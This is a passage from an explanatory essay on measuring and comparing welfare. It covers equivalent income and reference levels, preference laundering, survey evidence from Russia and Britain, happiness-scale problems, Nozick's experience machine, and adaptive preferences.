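1. Ines at (1, 8) is better off than Ines at (5, 2), by her own ranking.
2. Ines at (5, 2) is as well off as Karl at (5, 2), because they have the same life.
3. Karl at (5, 2) is better off than Karl at (1, 8), by his own ranking.
4. Karl at (1, 8) is as well off as Ines at (1, 8), because they have the same life.

So the set can't include any two lives that people might rank in opposite orders. For any two lives in it, one must have at least as much of everything as the other. On a chart of income against health, such a set is a path along which neither ever falls. To compare two people, we find the point on the path that each considers exactly as good as their own life, and the person whose point is further along is better off. Fleurbaey and colleagues proved that this is the only way to respect everyone's preferences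 and keep dominance within such a set, provided the set contains a match for every possible life.

This method uses only people's rankings, but it escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem because, as with the Borda count, comparing two situations also depends on other options. Here those options are the matching lives on the path. The theorem about paths does not determine which path to use.

### Equivalent income

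The simplest path keeps health and all other non-income conditions at a fixed reference level and varies only income. A person's equivalent income is the income at which they would find life under the reference conditions exactly as good as their actual situation. It equals their actual income minus the most they would pay to move to the reference conditions. It is closely related to money-metric utility, which fixes prices instead.

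The table gives the equivalent incomes of Rosa, Tomas and Mina in thousands, first with full health as the reference and then with the illness that Rosa and Tomas share.

| | Income | Reference: full health | Reference: poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 |
| Tomas | 30 | 30 − 3 = 27 | 30 |
| Mina | 24 | 24 | 35 |

With full health as the reference, Rosa is the worst off and Tomas the best off. Yet Rosa has the same illness as Tomas and an income 10 thousand higher, and both would rather have her income than his. Giving up dominance means accepting rankings like this. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert accept them because they think a richer person who cares more about health can legitimately claim to be worse off than a poorer person with the same condition. That seems right for Rosa, who would give up half her income to be well. But a reader who still thinks she must be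 better off than Tomas has a reason to reject equivalent income altogether, not just to adjust it.

With poor health as the reference, Rosa and Tomas are already at the reference level, so their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes. Mina is healthy. If she would need an income of 35 thousand a year in poor health to be as well off, by her own ranking, as she is now, her equivalent income is 35 thousand. The order is now reversed, with Tomas worst off and Rosa best off, even though nobody's life or ranking has changed.

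### Choosing the reference level

When people's rankings differ, any measure of this kind depends on a reference, so the choice of reference needs a defence. Decancq and colleagues suggest picking a level at which we are content to ignore preferences and just compare incomes, because when two people are both at the reference level, their equivalent incomes equal their actual incomes, whatever their preferences.

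Full health passes this test fairly well. If Rosa and Tomas were both cured, it would be strange to take money from Rosa just because she enjoys being healthy more than he does. Fleurbaey points out that people who write about income inequality in a healthy population never suggest adjusting for how much each person values health. Poor health fails the test because, when two people are ill, it matters how much each of them minds.

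The choice of reference level also affects who gets help. A higher level lowers the equivalent income of everyone who falls short of it, and lowers it most for those who care most about the condition. If policy gives priority to the worst off, using full health as the reference favours ill people who badly want to be well, which seems sensible for health.

The test is harder to apply to other parts of life. People disagree about how many hours of work are normal, so Decancq and colleagues suggest using a different reference for each person, such as the hours that person would find ideal. For goods with no natural limit, they would use a high level or the median, which they admit is rather ad hoc. The method therefore works best for conditions nearly everyone wants, like good health or having a job, and its rankings are more open to challenge when it includes housing, leisure or friendship.

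Judging by equivalent income can also favour a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one, a problem that Blackorby and Donaldson found in money-metric utility. In an example from Fleurbaey, two people in only fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. If the poorer one gives 10 to the richer, their equivalent incomes become 75 and 190, and the total rises from 230 to 265. Fleurbaey replies that if we would prefer 75 and 190 to 80 and 150 for two healthy people, we should prefer them here too. He also expects dramatic cases to be rare, as long as we give enough extra weight to the worse off.

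A theorem that Fleurbaey and Schokkaert report leads to a more radical answer. Suppose that a ranking of policies meets three conditions:

- It favours a policy that everyone prefers.
- It depends only on which lives each person finds as good as the ones they would have under the policies.
- It never objects to a transfer of income from a richer to a poorer person in equal health, if the two have the same preferences or are both perfectly healthy.

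Such a ranking must always favour the policy under which the lowest equivalent income, with full health as the reference, is higher. The conditions together imply absolute priority for the worst off (maximin), though none of them includes it explicitly. Someone who finds maximin too extreme could take the theorem as a reason to doubt one of the conditions. An obvious candidate is the second, which rules out any information about how strongly people feel.

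### Laundering a ranking

So far we have assumed that each person's ranking is sound. Adler and Decancq give two examples of people whose rankings are not. Ann's preferences are whimsical and inconsistent, and Bob based his on fake news. Theorists who want to respect preferences usually launder them first, replacing a person's actual ranking with the one they would have if they were well informed and consistent. Some would also remove preferences they find ethically unacceptable, such as sadistic ones.

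Laundering preferences can change who counts as worst off. Suppose Tomas would pay only 3 thousand for full health because he wrongly thinks his illness will soon clear up. If he knew it was permanent, he would pay 12 thousand. Using this informed preference lowers his equivalent income from 27 thousand to 18 thousand, so he replaces Rosa as the worst off of the three.

Most people would accept this correction, because Tomas himself would want to make it if he learned the facts. But someone still has to decide how much information is enough, which inconsistencies matter and how to remove them. Adler and Decancq call this a topic for normative discussion and take no position on the details. The case for removing sadistic preferences is different. A sadist may be well informed and perfectly consistent, so whoever removes his preference is applying their own moral standard and can't defend the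 change by appeal to his autonomy. It may still be right to ignore his preference when deciding policy, but that is a claim about what society owes him, not about what is good for him by his own ranking.

Fleurbaey and colleagues think we should respect a person's ranking unless we have a reason to believe it is flawed, for instance because of poor information or questionable social customs. They add that even when a ranking is flawed, falling back on reported satisfaction is not the best way to correct it. Poor information is usually easy to recognise, but it is much harder to identify a questionable social custom without relying on some independent view of what is good for people, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

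### Estimating rankings in Russia

To calculate equivalent incomes for real people, researchers have to find out how those people rank lives. One way is to study their choices, but these reveal little about conditions that people can't choose, such as Rosa's illness. Another is to ask people directly what they would give up to be healthy, as Fleurbaey and others did in a survey in Marseille. This comes closest to the definition of equivalent income, but economists disagree sharply about how far to trust answers to hypothetical questions about money.

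The third way is to infer people's trade-offs from satisfaction surveys, while ignoring the overall levels of satisfaction. If one step up in health raises people's satisfaction as much as a certain rise in income does, we can infer that they find the two changes about equally good. The earlier argument against measuring welfare by satisfaction doesn't rule this out, because high aspirations might make someone less satisfied at every level of health and income without affecting this trade-off.

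Fleurbaey and colleagues applied this method to 5,340 people in the 2000 Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. They related satisfaction, on a five-point scale, to health, housing, unemployment and household spending adjusted for household size. They treated other characteristics, such as age, marriage and religion, as influences on people's aspirations or preferences rather than parts of a good life. They acknowledge that this is an ethical decision, and that one could well count family relationships as part of a good life.

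In the simplest version of their equation, one step up a five-point health scale goes with about as much extra satisfaction as tripling spending. Health mattered more to older and more educated people, so a fuller version gave these groups different rankings. They used this version to calculate each person's equivalent spending, taking perfect health, not being unemployed and a median-quality home as the reference. The table describes the worst-off fifth under each of three measures.

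| Worst-off fifth, measured by | Average spending | Average health (1 to 5) | Average age | Unemployed | Widowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,088 | 2.96 | 48 | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Equivalent spending | 2,096 | 2.26 | 60 | 14.4% | 27.7% |
| Satisfaction | 3,409 | 2.85 | 47 | 14.2% | 16.8% |

The people with the lowest equivalent spending were older, in worse health and more often widowed than the other two groups. The least satisfied people spent over 60% more than this group, and more than three times as much as the group with the lowest spending. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) used data from the same survey for 1995 to 2003 and again found that the different measures picked out different groups as worst off. With data from several years, researchers can follow the same people and see more clearly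 whether their aspirations have changed.

The results for 2000 show that the choice of measure matters in practice, but they are weak evidence of any individual's own ranking. The study assigned each person the ranking it estimated for their age and education group. Its equation explained only about 23% of the variation in satisfaction. Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in people's frames of reference and ignore it, though some of it probably reflects loneliness, bad jobs and other troubles they didn't measure. Average equivalent spending in the worst-off fifth was 31. Taken literally, this means the group would give up more than 98% of its spending for perfect health, work and a median home, which is hard to believe.

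### Do choices and satisfaction give the same answer?

If different ways of estimating preferences gave very different results, we would have little reason to think any of them captured people's own rankings. Akay, Bargain and Jara (2019), in *"Fair" Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes*, tested for such differences with British survey data from 1996 to 2005. They studied single people of working age and considered only income and free time. They estimated preferences once from the hours people chose to work, and once from how satisfied people were with their income and leisure. From each set of estimates, they calculated how much unearned income each person would need, if paid work brought in nothing, to be as well off as they actually were.

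The two methods gave similar results. The correlation between people's ranks was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the difference in rank was not statistically significant for 77% of the 4,549 observations. Of those in the bottom fifth under one method, 80% were also in the bottom fifth under the other. However, men and Londoners ranked higher when the estimates came from choices, because they worked longer hours than their satisfaction seemed to justify.

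However, part of this agreement comes from the method itself. Both calculations use the same person's income and hours, and differ only in the estimated trade-off between the two. For people without a job, this measure is the same whichever preferences one uses. Akay and colleagues also tried a different measure, the hourly wage that would make someone as well off as they are now if they had no other income. The correlation fell to 0.76 and the overlap among the worst off to 63%. When they kept the original measure but used satisfaction with life as a whole, the correlation was 0.69.

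The researchers also left out people who were looking for work, whose hours are the weakest evidence of what they want. Even among the rest, they could not tell why the two methods sometimes disagreed. A single mother who works few hours may prefer it that way, may be unable to afford childcare, or may think that her child would suffer if she worked more. We could rely on her choice in the first case but not in the second. The third is harder to classify, since it could reflect a constraint or a goal that matters more to her than her own satisfaction. The study gives some support to the idea that people have stable preferences about work and money that more than one method can detect. It doesn't test preferences about health or other conditions that people can't choose, which is where equivalent income differs most from ordinary income.

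### People who aren't sure

Someone who has been ill since birth may have no idea how much income they would give up for full health. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert doubt that anyone has a complete ranking of all possible lives, and they expect people to be less certain about lives further from their own. They keep the approach but follow Bernheim and Rangel in accepting that preferences have gaps, and they replace each person's equivalent income with a range.

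Suppose Rosa would definitely pay 14 thousand for full health and definitely not 24 thousand, but is unsure about the amounts in between. Her equivalent income is then between 16 and 26 thousand. If Tomas is sure he would pay 2 thousand but not 5 thousand, his equivalent income is between 25 and 28 thousand. Mina is already healthy, so hers is exactly 24 thousand.

The cautious approach is to compare two people only when their ranges don't overlap. We can then say that Tomas is better off than Mina, but we can't rank Rosa against either of them. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert propose two rules that allow more comparisons. Under their safety principle, the person whose range has the lower bottom end counts as worse off, which makes Rosa the worst off of the three. The reason for this rule is that if we make a mistake, it shouldn't be to overlook somebody in a really bad situation. The other rule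 ranks one person below another only if neither end of the first person's range is higher and at least one is lower. It puts Rosa below Tomas, but doesn't rank her against Mina, because Rosa's range extends both below and above 24.

The safety principle gives a clear answer more often, but some of its rankings are odd. If two people have the same income and illness, the one who is less sure how much they would pay for a cure may count as worse off just because their range extends lower. This might be a reasonable precaution when a health service is deciding whom to examine first, but it is less attractive as an account of who is actually worse off, since being unsure of one's preferences is not in itself a misfortune.

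### Values instead of preferences

Jill's promise to stay sober is a problem for respected preferences as well, because it can lead her to rank an evening with water above one with wine. *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (Haybron and Tiberius 2012) proposes that governments should promote people's "personal welfare values", the values they see as bearing on their own well-being, instead of their mere preferences. Jill herself then decides whether keeping the promise counts towards her welfare. It counts only if she thinks it makes her life go better, for example because she regards being a faithful partner as part of a good life.

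This view, which Haybron and Tiberius call pragmatic subjectivism, is about what policy should promote, not what welfare is, so a government could follow it without taking sides between hedonists and their opponents. It also gives less weight to passing wants, such as the desire for a cigarette in a smoker who sees no value in smoking.

Values, however, are harder to turn into a measure. Haybron and Tiberius suggest several ways of finding out what people value, but conclude that no single method is authoritative and that there will often be some indeterminacy. Even a full list of someone's values would not show how to trade one off against another. Rosa and Tomas may both value health and independence, but to compare their welfare we would still need to know how much of one each would give up for the other, which again requires a ranking and a reference level. A government could use values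 to decide which parts of life to include in the ranking, then use equivalent income to compare people.

Haybron and Tiberius want the main official measures of well-being to include how happy and satisfied people are, because many people value being happy. Fleurbaey and his co-authors could accept this use of surveys for feelings, which are one part of the life that people rank, but not for satisfaction as the final measure of how well off someone is.

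## Subjective utility: measuring happiness and satisfaction

Fleurbaey and his co-authors let each person decide how much their own feelings count. Hedonists think money and health matter only through their effect on how people feel. Researchers who agree, or who think feelings are the best available evidence of welfare, usually ask people how happy or satisfied they are. Tomas is the worst off of our three people by this measure, with a score of 5 out of 10, compared with 7 for Mina and 8 for Rosa. He may be lonely or hate his job, which the other measures would miss, or he may feel much as Rosa does but give lower scores.

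### Pleasure, happiness and satisfaction

Researchers measure at least three different things under the name of happiness.

| What they measure | How they measure it | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | Prompt people at random times, or take them through yesterday episode by episode | How happy do you feel right now? |
| Happiness over a period | Ask about the period, or add up momentary ratings | Were you happy much of the time last week? |
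| Life satisfaction | Ask for one overall judgement | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? |

Suppose Ines rates her feelings from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral. On Saturday she cycles for three hours at a rating of 4 and then sits in traffic for an hour at −2. Her total for the four hours is

3 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = 10

and her average is 2.5. This total doesn't depend on what Ines thinks of the day afterwards. It does assume that an hour at 4 is worth two hours at 2, so her ratings have to be cardinal and need a real zero.

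Life satisfaction is a judgement, and it can differ a lot from the sum of someone's momentary feelings. The parents of a new baby may have many unpleasant hours and still be very satisfied with their lives. The earlier objection that people with higher aspirations report less satisfaction with the same life applies mainly to questions about life satisfaction. Many surveys measure something between momentary feelings and life satisfaction. Angner (2009), in *The Politics of Happiness*, quotes a well-known American question from 1960, in which people say whether, taking everything together, they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. According to *Income, personality, and subjective financial well-being*, most researchers use broad questions meant to capture both feelings and overall judgements.

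### The case for going back to Bentham

Decancq and colleagues describe how happiness came back into economics. While Rawls, Dworkin and Sen were persuading many welfare economists that happiness was the wrong standard for welfare, other researchers were getting better at measuring it. Some of them, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Richard Layard, concluded that if we can now measure utility, we should return to Bentham's approach. Decancq and colleagues complain that this literature has largely ignored the philosophers' objections.

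Kahneman distinguished between decision utility, which we infer from choices, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They seem to have remembered how it ended and neglected how long it lasted. If choices can go wrong like this, they are poor evidence of how people feel.

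In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that most people ultimately want happiness, and want money only as a means to it. Ng also explains why even well-informed choices can mislead an observer. When a child's schoolmates all get expensive birthday presents, the parents feel they have to buy them too. Each family controls only its own earning and spending, so it can't make everyone spend less. An economist who sees the parents working long hours may infer that they value extra income highly, when much of its value to them lies in keeping up with others.

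Ng thinks it obvious that happiness is cardinal. Most of us would rather stay as we are than be bitten by an ant, and would rather be bitten by an ant than be thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. Someone who believed that preferences only rank options could not say that the second preference is stronger than the first. Ng adds that happiness has a natural zero, the point at which a person is neither enjoying life nor suffering.

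Some supporters of these measures want governments to publish national well-being accounts alongside national income figures. Angner points out that such accounts would still add up or average people's welfare, as the economic figures do, and so would ignore how it is distributed. But the objection is to adding or averaging the scores, and a government could instead use them to find the worst-off person and help them first.

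### Using the same scale

To conclude that Tomas is worse off than Rosa, we have to assume that a 5 from him means what a 5 from her would mean. Most happiness researchers assume this without testing it. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues tested it in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), using calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For instance, they showed people circles in different shades and asked how dark each one was, from 0 to 100. People who give different numbers for the same circle are probably using the scale differently.

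Here is how such answers could affect our three people, with their satisfaction scores converted to the same 0–100 scale. The numbers are invented, with large differences to make the method easy to follow.

| | Light circle | Medium circle | Dark circle | Reported satisfaction | Adjusted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 20 | 50 | 80 | – | – |
| Mina | 20 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
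| Rosa | 50 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 65 |
| Tomas | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

Rosa's satisfaction score of 80 is halfway between her ratings for the medium and dark circles. The average respondent's halfway point is 65, so her adjusted score is 65. Tomas rates his satisfaction the same as the dark circle, which the average respondent rates at 80, so his adjusted score is 80. After the adjustment, Rosa is worst off and Tomas is best off.

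Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe each person's use of the scale fairly well: how far their answers are shifted up or down, and how far they are stretched or squeezed. Both varied considerably among the 3,358 online workers in the main sample. People who gave higher numbers to the calibration questions also tended to report higher well-being. When the researchers removed differences in scale use and random error, the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half. The gaps in life satisfaction between demographic groups barely changed, but some of the gaps in anxiety changed more.

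Averages for large groups may therefore be fairly safe, while comparisons between individuals are not. The correction doesn't solve this problem, because with a realistic number of calibration questions the estimates for any one person are biased and noisy. Benjamin and colleagues use these estimates only to correct averages and other statistics for whole groups. They also estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are habits that carry over from one subject to another. The rest are specific to a subject, so researchers can't detect them from ratings of circles. They can instead ask people to rate an imaginary person's satisfaction, but respondents may fill in the missing details differently. Caspar Kaiser, a reviewer in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), called the study a "major methodological innovation".

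Some people also round their answers to a few prominent values, such as 0, 5 and 10, so Tomas's 5 could stand for a 6 or 7. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who rounds this way. As a result, researchers have underestimated how much extra income raises life satisfaction.

There is better evidence that each person uses the scale consistently over time. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik of people in a long-running German survey. The researchers showed participants nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over the years and asked which looked most like their own lives. Their choices matched the satisfaction scores they had given in the past. This helps us judge whether Tomas is happier than he was ten years ago, but not whether he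 is happier than Rosa, because each could be consistent and still use a different scale.

Calibration can show whether Tomas rarely gives high numbers in general, and if he does, that is a good reason to adjust his score. Robbins would still object, because we can't give two people the same feeling of satisfaction and compare the numbers they give it, as we can with a circle.

### Relabelling the answers

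Even if everyone uses the scale the same way, we may not be able to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns say whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. A researcher has to turn these answers into numbers before averaging them.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
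| Northtown | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Southtown | 30 | 35 | 35 | 2.05 | 2.75 |

Northtown is happier if the three answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, but Southtown is happier if they are scored 1, 2 and 5. Both sets of scores put the answers in the right order, and the respondents didn't report how far apart the answers are. Southtown ranks higher whenever the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than a third larger than the step from the lowest answer to "pretty happy".

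If Northtown had fewer people in the bottom category than Southtown and more in the top one, no choice of scores would reverse the ranking. But people who give the same answer may still differ in how happy they are. If Southtown's very happy people are ecstatic and Northtown's are only just happy enough to say so, Southtown could still have the higher average. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that ranking two groups without assumptions about such differences requires conditions so strict that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

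Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimating its average and spread. Bond and Lang show that this is enough only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose the first group has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Now replace each person's happiness *x* with e^*x*, which leaves everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the new average is e^(*m* + *s*²/2):

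- First group: e^(1 + 1/2) ≈ 4.5
- Second group: e^(0 + 4/2) ≈ 7.4

The second group now has the higher average. Bond and Lang used such transformations to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, a companion paper with the same main title, lists these areas, including the effects of marriage and disability and the finding that people are least happy in middle age. Bond and Lang's tests also rejected the assumption that different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way.

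Relabelling affects averages and totals but not the ranking of Rosa, Mina and Tomas, because 8, 7 and 5 always stay in the same order. The problem is therefore more serious for a utilitarian than for someone who wants to help the worst-off individual. A researcher could avoid it by comparing medians, which depend only on the order of the answers. But the median resident is "pretty happy" in both towns, so comparing medians doesn't show which town is happier.

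### How much distortion is likely?

A result may still be sound if only a far-fetched relabelling of the answers could reverse it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how people space the answers. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers 0 to 10 on a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant when rating their satisfaction. They then scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which one gap takes up the whole range. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

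For three answers, their index is the difference between the two gaps divided by the whole range. Scores of 1, 2 and 5 have gaps of 1 and 3, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5, which is far more distortion than average. But Northtown loses its lead at gaps of 3 and 4, where the index is only 1/7, or about 0.14. So we should not put much trust in that lead, though the comparison is rough because the survey used a longer scale.

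Kaiser and Lepinteur applied this test to 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. Some relabelling could reverse about 60% of the estimates, but a relabelling no more distorted than average could reverse only about 25%. Such modest relabellings reversed almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. They also found similar estimates whether people chose from a few answers or used a continuous scale, which suggests that differences within each category matter less than Bond and Lang feared.

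The relative sizes of effects are much less reliable. Even modest relabelling of the satisfaction scale can greatly change estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment. This is a problem for equivalent income too, since the Russian study inferred people's trade-offs between health and spending from this kind of ratio. Economists who ignore the overall level of satisfaction therefore still have to make assumptions about the scale.

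*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether satisfaction scores predict behaviour, using surveys that followed people for 20 to 34 years in Britain, Germany and Australia. People who were less satisfied with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital, respectively, the following year, and the relationship was fairly close to a straight line. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than income, education, marital status and other such facts combined, though often by a small margin.

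People's scores carry information, which is good evidence against the view that they are made up on the spot. But to conclude from the straight line that the steps on the scale are equal, we have to assume that the chance of leaving a job also rises in equal steps as satisfaction itself falls, and nobody has shown that it does. The main analysis also compares each person with their own average, so if Tomas always gave scores two points lower than Rosa for the same feeling, that difference would be removed before it could affect the result.

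### Counting noticeable steps

If we can't trust the numbers people give, we might look for a unit in the feelings themselves. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and assumed as a first principle that all such increases are equal, whoever has them. Ng derives a version of this principle from other axioms and has used it to measure happiness. The derivation relies on the fact that people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences.

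Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, show that we can find the smallest changes a person notices by looking only at her choices. Suppose Ines doesn't care whether her flat is at 18.0 or 18.3 degrees, or at 18.3 or 18.6, but prefers 18.6 to 18.0. If she were truly indifferent in the first two cases, she should be indifferent in the third. Her choices make sense if each change of 0.3 degrees was too slight for her to notice. If we find how large a change must be before she shows a preference, we can count the noticeable steps between a cold flat and a warm one.

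Suppose Ines notices temperature changes of half a degree, while Karl notices only changes of two degrees or more. A charity can heat one of their flats from 15 to 21 degrees.

| | Smallest change noticed | Steps from 15 to 21 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.5 degrees | 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 |
| Karl | 2 degrees | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |

If every step counts equally, heating Ines's flat does four times as much good. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) prove in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that if society's preferences meet a weak condition, they follow a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their smallest noticeable difference, so a person who makes finer distinctions counts for more.

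This gives Robbins the observable unit he thought impossible, but it could also help his imaginary visitor. If members of the upper caste had trained themselves to notice tiny differences in food and clothing, the method would favour giving them more of both. Edgeworth himself accepted that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should have more. Avoiding this conclusion requires doubting that noticeable steps are equal. There is some reason to doubt it, because noticing a difference and caring about it are different things. For example, Karl may be miserable in the cold but unable to tell 15 degrees from 16.

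Counting steps gives comparable units, but it doesn't show who is better off overall. To show that, we would have to count each person's steps above or below Ng's natural zero, and that zero would have to be the same for everyone. Ng admits that the method isn't yet reliable and that measuring happiness is much harder than finding out which options people prefer. For most public decisions, Ng would add up what people are willing to pay and count every dollar equally, whoever receives it.

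### Do people choose what would make them happiest?

Ng's case depends partly on the claim that people ultimately want happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested a related claim with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and 6 hours of sleep.

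On average, people gave the same answer to both questions 83% of the time. The table shows some of the results for people who answered both. The Cornell figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Options | Sample | Same answer to both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
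|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | National | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Cornell | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Visiting family or saving money | Cornell | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Cornell | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Cornell | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Most mismatches go one way in every row except the fruit, where they split about evenly. We would expect an even split throughout if the mismatches were just careless answers. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people leaned towards money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Mismatches were more common in the decisions that students had named as important in their own lives. In the Denver sample, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction in 11% of cases, compared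 with 17% for predicted happiness.

The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other parts of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other 11 together explained 21%, and all 12 explained 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status still helped to predict choices after taking the student's own happiness into account.

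These choices were imagined, and asking people both questions may have encouraged some to give different answers to each. When separate groups answered each question, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. A defender of happiness could also argue that students who would take the practical career are making a mistake, perhaps because salaries are easier to compare than enjoyment, and the survey can't rule this out. But these students expected to be less happy in that career, so they didn't choose it because they thought it would feel better. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that such choices may not be mistakes, and mentions that Kahneman eventually gave up on happiness.

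### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick tested the same claim with a more extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making friends. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. The machine is a problem for satisfaction surveys as well as for measures of pleasure, since someone in the tank could sincerely report a satisfaction of 10 out of 10.

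Some philosophers reply that people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they prefer whatever they already have, much as Karl sticks with the default on his pension form. We can check this by reversing the case. Suppose you learn that you have been in the machine all along, and can either stay or leave for a real life that is quite different. Felipe De Brigard put a version of this to students in a study published in 2010, and close to half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, because if people refused the original offer only out of concern for reality, nearly all the students should have wanted to leave. But the same bias now favours staying, and about half still wanted to leave, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how their lives felt.

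Ng would probably be less troubled by the machine than most people. Ng has called for research into stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, with safeguards, so that many people could eventually use it. Ng also calls a preference irrational if it lowers a person's own happiness and doesn't come from ignorance or concern for others. By that definition, anyone who understands the machine and refuses it purely for their own sake is irrational. A hedonist can consistently say this, because people may want things that do them no good. But some fully informed people do want something other than happiness, which undercuts the argument that we should measure happiness because it is what people ultimately want.

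## Adaptive preferences: wants shaped by circumstances

Circumstances can shape people's preferences as well as their feelings. This is a problem for judging lives by preferences, which seems a natural alternative if people want things other than happiness. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it in response to a restricted set of options. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If we judged the fox by how far it gets what it wants, it would be no worse off than a fox with grapes to eat. People who have been poor or ill for years may likewise come to want less, or to be content with less, and their bad situation may then look acceptable to anyone who judges it by their wants or their contentment.

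### Four accounts

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster based his account on the fable of the fox and the grapes. On this account, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts), people find it painful to want what they can't have, and an unconscious process relieves the pain by removing the want. Elster's definition concerns only how the change comes about, not whether the person's life is going well.

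Sen worries that adapting to hardship can hide it. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still report being happy, he wrote, after learning "to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". Whether this happened unconsciously or through a deliberate effort to stay cheerful, he thinks the person's happiness is poor evidence of how well they are doing.

Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader define adaptive preferences partly by their content. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be. She counts a preference as adaptive if someone doesn't want an item on the list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has distorted what they want. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think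 they would have formed it in good conditions.

Elster's and Khader's accounts disagree about some cases. According to Elster, a wealthy man who unconsciously stops wanting a title he can't get has an adaptive preference. Khader's account excludes this case because the man can flourish without a title. But it may include a girl who has never thought of going to school because no girl in her village goes. She doesn't meet Elster's definition, since she never had a frustrated desire to get rid of. Khader's definition fits our worries about deprivation better, but to apply it we need a view of flourishing that doesn't come from the girl's own preferences. Elster needs no such view, but we can't use his definition to judge whether she is badly off.

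### Learning, planning and making the best of things

Elster distinguished sour grapes from other ways people come to want what they have. Suppose Ines wanted to be a touring musician, never got an offer, and now says she prefers teaching. She may have learned that she hates touring, perhaps by spending a month on the road with a friend's band. She may have deliberately tried to care less about touring and enjoy teaching more, as Stoics and Buddhists advise. Elster called this character planning. Or, as in sour grapes, her interest in touring may have faded without her noticing because failing hurt.

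Elster suggested distinguishing learning from sour grapes by asking what would happen if the missing option became available. If a band offered Ines a place, she would turn it down if she had really learned that she hates touring, but would probably find that she wanted to go if her preference was sour grapes. The test is helpful but not conclusive, since a preference that began as sour grapes can become a habit.

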